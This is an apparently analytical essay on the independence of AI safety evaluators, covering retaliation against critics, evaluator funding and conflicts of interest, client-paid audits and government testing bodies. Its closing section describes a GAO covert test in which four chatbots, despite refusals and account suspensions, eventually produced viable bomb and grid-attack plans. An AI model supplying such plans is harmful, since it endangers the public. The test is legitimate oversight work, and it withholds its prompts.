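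The US government holds that foreigners have no right to enter the country while they press American companies to censor Americans. CCDH does press companies, campaigning for platforms to remove content and for advertisers to use their influence. But publishing research and urging a company to act on it is ordinary advocacy. HateAid was also an official trusted flagger in the EU, so the US government penalized people for work that another government had approved.

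Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced detention and deportation as well as a visa ban. He sued and obtained a temporary restraining order. On September 8, 2026, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the suit but left the restraining order in place. She wrote that Ahmed might well have valid claims, but that a recent appeal ruling left the court without jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). CCDH's response, *We will not be silenced* (2026), describes the threatened deportation as a consequence of Ahmed's work on online safety.

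The court did not decide whether the government may deport someone for such work. Until a court does, evaluators with foreign staff in the United States face a risk that a company's safe harbor cannot remove. The dispute concerned social media, but CCDH now also tests chatbots, and officials could make the same accusation about a report that urges a developer to add filters.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

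In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Most had objected to its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. The demands were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. In it, OpenAI requested messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for details of everyone the group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

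Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it. The question was fair to ask of a group that had joined the dispute, but the request about SB 53 is harder to defend, because lobbying for a state safety law has little to do with whether OpenAI broke its promises to a co-founder.

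These groups mostly campaign and investigate rather than test products, but a subpoena could expose similar material held by an evaluator. Its files may identify teenagers who donated their conversations or employees who explained how a filter works. An organization that receives a subpoena has to search its records and hand them over, or pay a lawyer to object, even if it isn't accused of anything. Johnston also said that the subpoena to the Midas Project had made it hard for the group to get insurance.

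### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also act against its own employees over their dealings with outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three members of its safety team around the end of September 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The first reports said that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

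OpenAI and the researchers give very different accounts of the dismissals. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do. OpenAI's public explanation did not mention METR. Balesni's work involved other companies, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

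Wang's case seems to be about something else. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She also said the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the leak in public. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI asked an employee to explain its systems to investigators and then punished him for how he did it, without telling him which rule he had broken. Other employees would not know from this what they can safely say, so it would be safer for them to say less.

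The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and in November named it as one of its four embedded assessors. The restrictions on Apollo Research's conversations with staff are consistent with the warning about access, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals caused them.

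Whistleblower law may not help an employee in Korbak's position. SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects certain safety staff at large developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. That list does not include nonprofit evaluators, even those the company has invited in.

### Which evaluators have protection

The same finding can expose two evaluators to very different risks. If a government institute and a charity both report that a chatbot helps users make explosives, the developer can realistically sue only the charity.

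| Evaluator | Usual protection | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Legal mandate, state lawyers and often immunity from lawsuits | Pressure from its own government |
| Commercial auditor | A contract, professional insurance and often a cap on liability | Loss of the client, or claims from people who relied on a wrong verdict |
| University laboratory | University lawyers and insurance, and possible access under Article 40 | Account bans, visa problems, or a university that won't defend the work |
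| Embedded nonprofit | An agreement that authorizes its access | Early termination, and dismissal of employees who help it |
| Established advocacy group | Its own or donated lawyers, and anti-SLAPP laws in some places | Lawsuits, subpoenas and action against foreign staff |
| Small group or hobbyist | General free-speech law | All of these, with no money to respond |

An auditor's contract authorizes its tests, which protects it from accusations of hacking, but the client may also forbid publication. A group that tests without an invitation is free to publish but has to bear the legal risk of doing so.

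University lawyers represent the university, which may prefer dropping a study to defending it. Still, a university laboratory can get legal advice before a study starts, when advice is most useful. It can ask whether a test needs automation, whether the team may use fictional ages, and which records to keep in case of a dispute. A volunteer may not ask these questions until a threatening letter arrives.

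Anonymity protects hobbyist testers from some kinds of retaliation, but the company may be able to identify them by matching their published prompts to its logs.

A small group can reduce its exposure by testing only through accounts it is entitled to use, collecting no more personal data than it needs, and buying insurance before a dispute makes insurers wary. It could also work with a university or a larger nonprofit that agrees in writing to defend the results. The McGill team's API bill was $42, less than most lawyers charge for an hour, so for a group without such a partner, defending a test could cost thousands of times as much as running it.

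## Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators need money for staff, insurance and lawyers, and whoever provides it may gain influence over what they test and publish. An evaluator is financially independent of a company to the extent that the company cannot make it richer or poorer in response to its findings. To judge this, a reader needs to know who pays, whether the payment depends on the result, who can end it, and what share of the evaluator's income it makes up.

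A nonprofit has more reason to worry about how a donor will take a harsh report when that donor provides a large share of its income. A $500,000 gift is half the income of a nonprofit that raises $1 million a year, while one that raises $20 million could lose the gift and carry on much as before. The smaller nonprofit has far more reason to worry even if both have agreements that forbid the donor to interfere.

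An evaluator can be financially independent without being independent in other ways. METR takes no money from Anthropic but lacks full editorial independence, since Anthropic could redact its evidence. Social independence means having no friendships, marriages or career hopes that would make a harsh finding painful. Ideological independence means that the evaluator's beliefs don't determine the finding in advance. A retired engineer who funds every test from savings is financially independent, but may have decided before testing that chatbots are bad for children.

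### Members, donors and public money

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products since the 1930s, gets most of its income from members who pay to read its ratings. It carries no advertising and buys the products it tests as an ordinary customer would. In 2025 it tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying a person's voice without consent. No member pays enough to influence such findings, and the companies could not put pressure on Consumer Reports by cancelling subscriptions or advertising.

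Few evaluators of AI could support themselves on membership fees. Members pay for advice they can use, so a rating of family cars sells better than a test of the software in a welfare office. News sites also repeat a chatbot's rating within hours, which leaves readers little reason to pay for the rating. Even Consumer Reports has other income, including commissions from retailers when readers buy through its links. These commissions reward it for advising readers to buy something, even if they don't favour any brand.

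Common Sense Media also earns money. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, only half of its funding comes from philanthropy. A grant from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of Craigslist's founder, helped start its AI ratings and was also meant to support work on cybersecurity and privacy (Common Sense Media, 2023).

METR depends on donations. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that gave METR its first institutional-scale funding. Having many donors is safer for METR than having one, because each can withdraw only its own gift. But foundations also choose which dangers to fund research on. A donor concerned about AI systems escaping human control may never fund a test of the tenancy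 advice those systems give, so that advice could go untested even if no donor censors a report.

METR gets some public money. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from loss of control. Academic labs rely more heavily on public research grants. These usually run for a fixed term, and other scholars help select the projects, so a minister who dislikes a lab's findings can't easily cut its funding. But public funders can still cancel grants, as the US National Science Foundation did in April 2025 with grants for research on misinformation that it said no longer fitted its priorities.

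### Free access and company gifts

Free use of a model is a payment in kind. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone used about $400,000 worth. METR would lose one evaluation if a company withdrew tokens needed only to test that company's models, but all of METR's work would become more expensive if the company withdrew tokens that METR's engineers use every day. METR's funding statement gives no total for the tokens. An annual figure for each company would let readers compare them with METR's cash income.

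Universities have a deeper version of the problem, according to Meredith Whittaker's essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). Whittaker, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the industry, argues that the AI advances of the previous decade came largely from data and computing power that a few companies controlled. Academics who wanted to work on the most advanced AI therefore needed those companies' cloud credits, grants, data or part-time jobs. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military paid for so much science that it shaped which questions scientists asked. Public money may not end this dependence, because a national computing programme for researchers would probably rent much of its capacity from the same firms.

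Whittaker argues from history and does not measure how much company money changes findings. Her argument also applies better to building models than to testing them. Training a frontier model requires a company's computers, but the McGill team tested four companies' products with only a university processor and a small budget. Such a team does need a company's permission to keep its accounts open. A university lab that takes no money from a company can also still lose its best students to it, and a doctoral student who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to choose a thesis topic other than testing OpenAI's products.

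A company can reduce its influence by funding a group of researchers instead of one evaluator. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* (November 2026) pledges $2 million to a scientific network that will develop shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms protect each paper, but they offer less protection when the second round of funding is decided, because OpenAI can give or withhold that money after reading the first round's results.

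### Common Sense Media and the companies it rates

Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI, opposed it and campaigned alongside it, and now accepts money from its foundation. Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with the company to write AI guidelines and educational materials. The two would also use Common Sense Media's ratings to choose family-friendly GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT, for OpenAI's online store. An organization that rates a company's products and helps choose what its store offers has a stake in both.

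The next year, Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, and lobbyists for OpenAI opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure on the issue, and OpenAI proposed a rival one.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their two proposed measures. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would have required companies to check users' ages, alert parents to signs of self-harm and undergo independent safety audits, with the results going to the state's attorney general. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said that his organization had written the measure and welcomed OpenAI's support.

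Other child-safety advocates objected to the measure's text and to how it was negotiated. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying together. Bennett's group and Tech Oversight California warned that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress and would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. The legislature would also have needed a two-thirds vote to amend it. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for.

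By then, the sponsors had put the measure on hold to negotiate with legislators. A new committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked nonprofits to endorse its priorities, and several later said they had not known that OpenAI was paying for it. OpenAI had pledged $10 million and was the committee's only funder as of April. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. The complaint is more about concealment than money, since a group that knew of the pledge could have decided for itself whether to join. There is no public evidence that any of the $10 million went to Common Sense Media's ratings.

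The legislature passed a different bill, Senate Bill 1119, at the end of August. Its authors included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember the excluded groups had been working with. It requires independent audits (Novak, 2026, *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*). Newsom signed it on September 10 with OpenAI's support, and chatbot companies that fail to act can face legal liability (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The critics' worst fear, a weak law that legislators could hardly amend, did not come true, perhaps partly because of the critics' objections.

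During these negotiations, in May, Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute with money from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest, as well as the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it owns a large stake in the company that makes ChatGPT. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to Tech Policy Press. The launch announcement lists the company funders but not how much they gave, so readers can't tell from it what share of the budget they supply.

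The institute has several safeguards. It alone is responsible for its standards and results. It discloses on its ChatGPT assessment page that some of its funders make products it evaluates. Its board of advisers excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partners. Former employees may serve. One adviser previously ran AI at Apple and at Google, whose Gemini chatbot Common Sense Media rates. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Tech Policy Press that the companies have no say in the tests, and that those it rates "yell" at it all the time. He asked people to judge the institute by its rigour.

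The Youth AI Safety Institute's October verdict on ChatGPT for Teens is the best evidence in its favour. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" before the institute's launch. Five months after the OpenAI Foundation appeared on the list of funders, the institute gave ChatGPT a worse rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on OpenAI to "pause marketing the product".

An institute that judges one funder harshly could still favour funders in subtler ways, such as testing a funder's rivals first or delaying a test of its weakest product. Among the ratings that Tech Policy Press listed in May, the mildest was "moderate risk", given to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is also a funder, though Claude may have been safer than the other products. The institute could check itself for bias by removing product names from the replies before its experts score them, and by publishing how it decides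 what to test next.

Reed said in May that the institute would only provide evidence and would leave advocacy to its parent, Common Sense Media. A call for a company to stop marketing a product goes beyond providing evidence, though a safety tester might reasonably make it. Common Sense Media has also campaigned for laws that require independent audits of chatbots. If the institute ever sold such audits, it would profit from a rule that its parent had helped to write, so it should say in advance whether it intends to sell them.

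### METR's policy and the effective altruism objection

METR's rules on money are stricter. Its founder, Barnes, writes that it has not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. It also refuses donations from those companies' employees, or donations made at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The second rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since people who own valuable shares in an AI company and worry about AI would be natural donors. METR also has to compete with the same companies for staff, as Barnes notes, so staying independent is expensive.

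METR can still receive money from people with a stake in the industry. One of its funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic. This breaks none of METR's rules, which concern companies and their employees, and Tallinn's gifts don't give Anthropic a way to punish METR. But a full account of financial interests would include donors' shareholdings as well as their employers.

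*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the movement's members consider AI a possible cause of human extinction. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

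METR replied that it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing answers the charge that an investigator's spouse was helping to run the organization under investigation, but the investigator would still ordinarily have to stand aside from future work on OpenAI. METR's published policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do.

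The objection combines two suspected biases that push in opposite directions. Someone who believes that AI may end the world has a reason to see danger in an ambiguous result, while someone whose spouse or former colleagues work at an AI company has a reason to see none. These biases would not fully cancel out, because belief probably mostly affects which risks METR studies, while personal ties mostly affect how bluntly it reports them. METR focuses heavily on loss of control and does little on discrimination or consumer harm. That fits the concern about belief, but it also fits METR's stated mission, and specializing in one kind of risk is not in itself a bias.

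Shared donors matter more when several evaluators confirm one another's work. Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, whose pooled funds support METR, both grew out of effective altruism. If three organizations with the same donors and friends agree that a model is dangerous, a sceptic has some reason to count them as fewer than three independent opinions. A useful response would be to give the same evidence to a competent team that doubts the danger and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

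| Evaluator | Who pays | Whether payment depends on the result | Who can end it | Share from companies it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Mainly members | No | Each member, for one subscription | No advertising income |
| METR | Donors and a small public contract | No | Each donor, and companies for free tokens | No cash, tokens of undisclosed value |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Philanthropists and companies | Companies have no say in results | Each funder | Undisclosed |
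| Commercial auditor | Usually the company under audit | Not directly, but repeat business may | The client | Potentially all |

### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor's client reads the report closely and decides whom to hire next year, whereas a donor to a nonprofit may never read its reports. Most audit contracts fix the fee in advance so that it doesn't depend on the verdict. Brundage and colleagues consider a fixed fee necessary but insufficient, because the auditor may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work.

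Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a client. If the client would renew the contract with 90% probability after a favourable opinion and 50% after an unfavourable one, an honest unfavourable opinion costs the auditor an expected $200,000 in the following year alone. This pressure exists even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions renewal, and it disappears only if the auditor expects a false opinion to cost at least as much. If exposure would cost $5 million in damages and lost clients, the auditor would have to believe the chance of exposure was at least 4%.

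Letting companies choose their auditors can distort results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe product, and their mistakes are independent. A company that quietly consults all five and publishes only the opinion it likes can get a false pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% if it hires one at random. The company could also learn which auditor is the most lenient and hire that one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for audit contracts partly to prevent this kind of shopping.

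People who sell evaluations acknowledge the problem. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". He proposes adding a layer of accreditors to check the auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs a commercial evaluation company under the name Humane Intelligence, thinks it is currently almost impossible to be a purely independent evaluator.

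Chowdhury also said that she helps clients define what "good" means in every engagement, because no clear standards exist. This is sensible when a firm wants to improve a car's navigation assistant, since the maker knows a lot about distracted drivers. In an audit for the public, however, it means that the company helps set the standard by which it is judged. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, says that clients can't tell which auditors are competent, so a client who wants a strict audit may hire a weak firm by mistake.

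In older professions, an auditor's independence comes into question when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could keep to such a limit. If all its clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven to stay within 15%, and at least ten to stay within 10%. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor would also need other kinds of client, such as hospitals or banks that use AI.

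### Evidence from New York's hiring law

New York City has tried mandatory audits that companies commission themselves. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but let the company choose the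 auditor and pay for the audit.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law's early period for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. It left key terms unclear, including which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers filled the gaps in ways that failed to protect applicants. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. The interviewees disagreed so widely about what a legitimate auditor was that the researchers identified four different roles.

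For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and only 18 had posted an audit. Employers can decide that their software falls outside the law, and nobody outside can check that decision. The missing audits could therefore mean that few employers used covered tools, that many ignored the law, or that some chose not to post results they disliked.

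*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, examines the audits that were published. These reports are a poor basis for judging whether a tool discriminates, partly because of what the law lets them leave out. An auditor can combine data from several employers, which may hide one employer's bias. The impact ratios also omit applicants whose race or sex is unknown, so they will not show if a tool mostly rejects people who declined to state their race.

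New York's experience supports only part of the case against client-paid audits. Nobody compared auditors paid by employers with auditors paid by others, so it is unclear how much client payment contributed to the law's failure. Vague definitions and weak enforcement would have undermined the audits whoever paid for them. When the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked, they found at least 17 possible violations where the agency had found one. The law's record shows more clearly that a requirement to hire an "independent auditor" does little if nobody establishes who qualifies, what the auditor must test, and whether the audit took place.

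### Accenture and the White House accord

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. Accenture has the staff and the experience of examining large companies that METR's team of six lacks, and it earns so much elsewhere that one assessment fee doesn't matter to it. But it has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude so that they could help clients adopt it.

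Accenture's business selling Claude-based services is a bigger concern than the fee Anthropic pays it, because a report that damaged confidence in Claude could hurt those sales. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between a firm's audits and its other work for the same client, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators rule out any other significant business with the company being evaluated. By that standard, Accenture is a weak choice as an independent check on Anthropic, though it can be a useful adviser. Anthropic could partly answer the concern by publishing what it pays Accenture and what Accenture earns from selling Claude-based services.

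Much more of this work is about to begin. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

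The companies will choose their auditors before the standards for internal controls are due, so a company could pick a firm whose methods suit it and then argue for standards that fit those methods. The new auditors could prevent this by keeping the right to change the scope of their work once the standards appear.

The accord also leaves the companies as the auditors' clients. A White House official told Curi in September that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Their expertise is a good reason to let them explain their systems to an auditor, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the auditor, just as a bank's knowledge of its own accounts wouldn't justify letting it choose who audits them. Responding to the general approach, Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI,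 said that safety measures based only on companies' goodwill are insufficient.

### Other ways to pay auditors and hold them to account

The most direct remedy is to stop the audited company from choosing the auditor, and experimental evidence supports this. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

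Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements.

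Some AI audits can be checked by repeating them, as in Gujarat. A second team could send an auditor's prompts to a chatbot a few days later and compare the failure rates, as long as the company had not updated the product. An assessment of whether a company's staff would notice a dangerous model is much harder to repeat. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for a child psychiatrist. A lottery within each speciality might include only two or three names, but even that would prevent a company from always picking the same friendly auditor.

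A pooled levy makes developers pay for audits without letting them choose the auditors. Every developer pays into a fund according to its size, and an independent body spends the money on audits. Even a levy of 0.1% on a company with revenue of $40 billion would raise $40 million a year, twice the Youth AI Safety Institute's budget. No company could defund an auditor it disliked by withholding its own share. The companies might still try to influence the fund together, for example by lobbying for a lower rate after a year of critical audits, so the law would have to fix the rate for several years at a time.

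Insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to want accurate audits, because they lose money on claims when they underestimate a risk. This works for harms that lead to claims. An insurer would care much more about a coding agent that deletes a customer's records than about a chatbot that slowly makes teenagers lonelier, because courts are unlikely to award damages for loneliness. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model and note that there is little evidence on any of them. In January 2026 they urged the field to make progress on alternatives by the end of the year. The accord's companies will instead hire their own auditors by then.

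Legal liability would discourage careless or dishonest opinions. If people who relied on a false certificate could recover their losses from the auditor, the $200,000 gained by keeping a client happy would be less attractive. But auditors are small compared with the companies they examine, so one serious accident could bankrupt an auditor that had made an honest mistake. Auditors might then refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where an audit is worth most. A developer might also sue over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a limited safe harbor for auditors who follow established good practice, while taking care that either the developer or the auditor remains liable. Brown would like insurance designed for AI auditors, but insurers will find it hard to price until courts or legislators decide who is responsible when an approved system causes harm.

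Auditors also need to be competent, so Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity. Academics could train as part-time auditors, which would enlarge the pool. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, set standards, inspect completed audits, and have the power to fine auditors or revoke their credentials. A government would have the final say on the standards. To guard against capture, the nonprofit would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. It could inspect an audit by, for example, giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether the conclusions match.

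The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed with false accounts that its auditor had approved. The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the general failure rate. Even so, two decades of inspection have exposed failures in client-paid audits without making those audits reliable, and AI has no equivalent body to expose such failures.

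The proposal's backers have interests too. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. All of them would gain influence, and some might gain work, if governments made audits compulsory. They also know the most about how current audits fall short. Their plan would constrain some of them, since an inspector could examine their work and take away their credentials.

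Under a central fund or an official inspectorate, auditors would no longer have to please OpenAI or Google, but they would have to satisfy whoever ran it. A government that appointed the managers could favour auditors who avoided politically awkward subjects. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the oversight body's board members, so that no single government could control it.

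## Government institutes and their independence from politics

Governments already run their own evaluators, with powers no nonprofit can match. But a minister or president who controls an evaluator may be able to suppress its findings or choose what it looks for.

### What public authority adds

A public evaluator may have a legal mandate, which gives companies a reason to answer its questions. With public money, it doesn't have to depend on donors or clients. Its staff can also get security clearances to see classified information, which is necessary to test for some of the gravest risks. For example, a tester can't tell whether a chatbot has revealed a nuclear secret without knowing the secret. Anthropic has therefore worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons.

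Only some public evaluators can force a company to cooperate. Regulators often can. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine a developer that refuses access. AI institutes generally test by agreement with developers. The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its new institute was not a regulator. Legislative watchdogs work for a parliament and mainly audit the government. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, has a right to federal agencies' records and can sue for them, but it has no general right to an AI company's.

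An institute that tests models by agreement with developers can still get far more access than a customer. According to CyberScoop, between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal safety policies and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development, and to the classifier system that protects it.

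Both companies could have refused, but a company may hesitate to refuse a government institute because other parts of the government have power over the company. The US center that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026, that department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

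### Three public evaluators

The UK founded its institute in November 2023 as part of its science and technology department. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It publishes research and gives away Inspect, its testing software, so a nonprofit can use the same tools. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models.

The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". In 2025 the Commerce Department made it the industry's main contact in government and assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for national security risks, and assess foreign rivals' AI systems.

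ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The American center has half the budget of the Youth AI Safety Institute. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee that a government evaluator will be better equipped than a nongovernmental one, even in the country where most of the leading developers are based.

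GAO is much larger, with about 3,500 staff and $812 million for the 2026 financial year, but most of its staff audit areas such as defence contracts and health spending. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) lists cybersecurity expertise, a network of outside experts and an Innovation Lab among the agency's strengths. GAO needs the outside experts for questions beyond its auditors' knowledge. The lab tries out AI tools for GAO's own use and doesn't test companies' products.

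The three bodies differ most in what they publish. GAO released three reports on AI in three days in November 2026: a test of four chatbots, *AI and Cybersecurity*, and a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health. The *Spotlight* noted that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

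| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | Ministers | The Commerce Department | Congress |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million | About $812 million, mostly for other work |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team with no permanent director | About 3,500, few of them AI specialists |
| Access to AI systems | Unreleased models and safeguards, by agreement | Models at several stages, by agreement | Ordinary user access in its chatbot test |
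| Publication | Research, tools and some test results | Stopped during 2026 | Public reports, with dangerous details left out |

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security or the economy. GAO usually audits the government, so a secret test of private companies' products was a departure. Its design, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, was simple:

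1. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.
2. It used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.
3. It randomly assigned each platform to one scenario and gave it a letter, so that readers would not know which platform had produced which plan.
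4. In spring 2026, its staff prompted the platforms without telling the companies.
5. Its staff and outside experts checked those parts of the plans that they could safely verify.

All four platforms produced an attack plan that GAO judged viable, each in less than 12 hours, even though every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. GAO's checks of the plans included visiting the proposed sites and, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), consulting the commander of a big-city bomb squad. GAO did not publish its prompts or the technical instructions.

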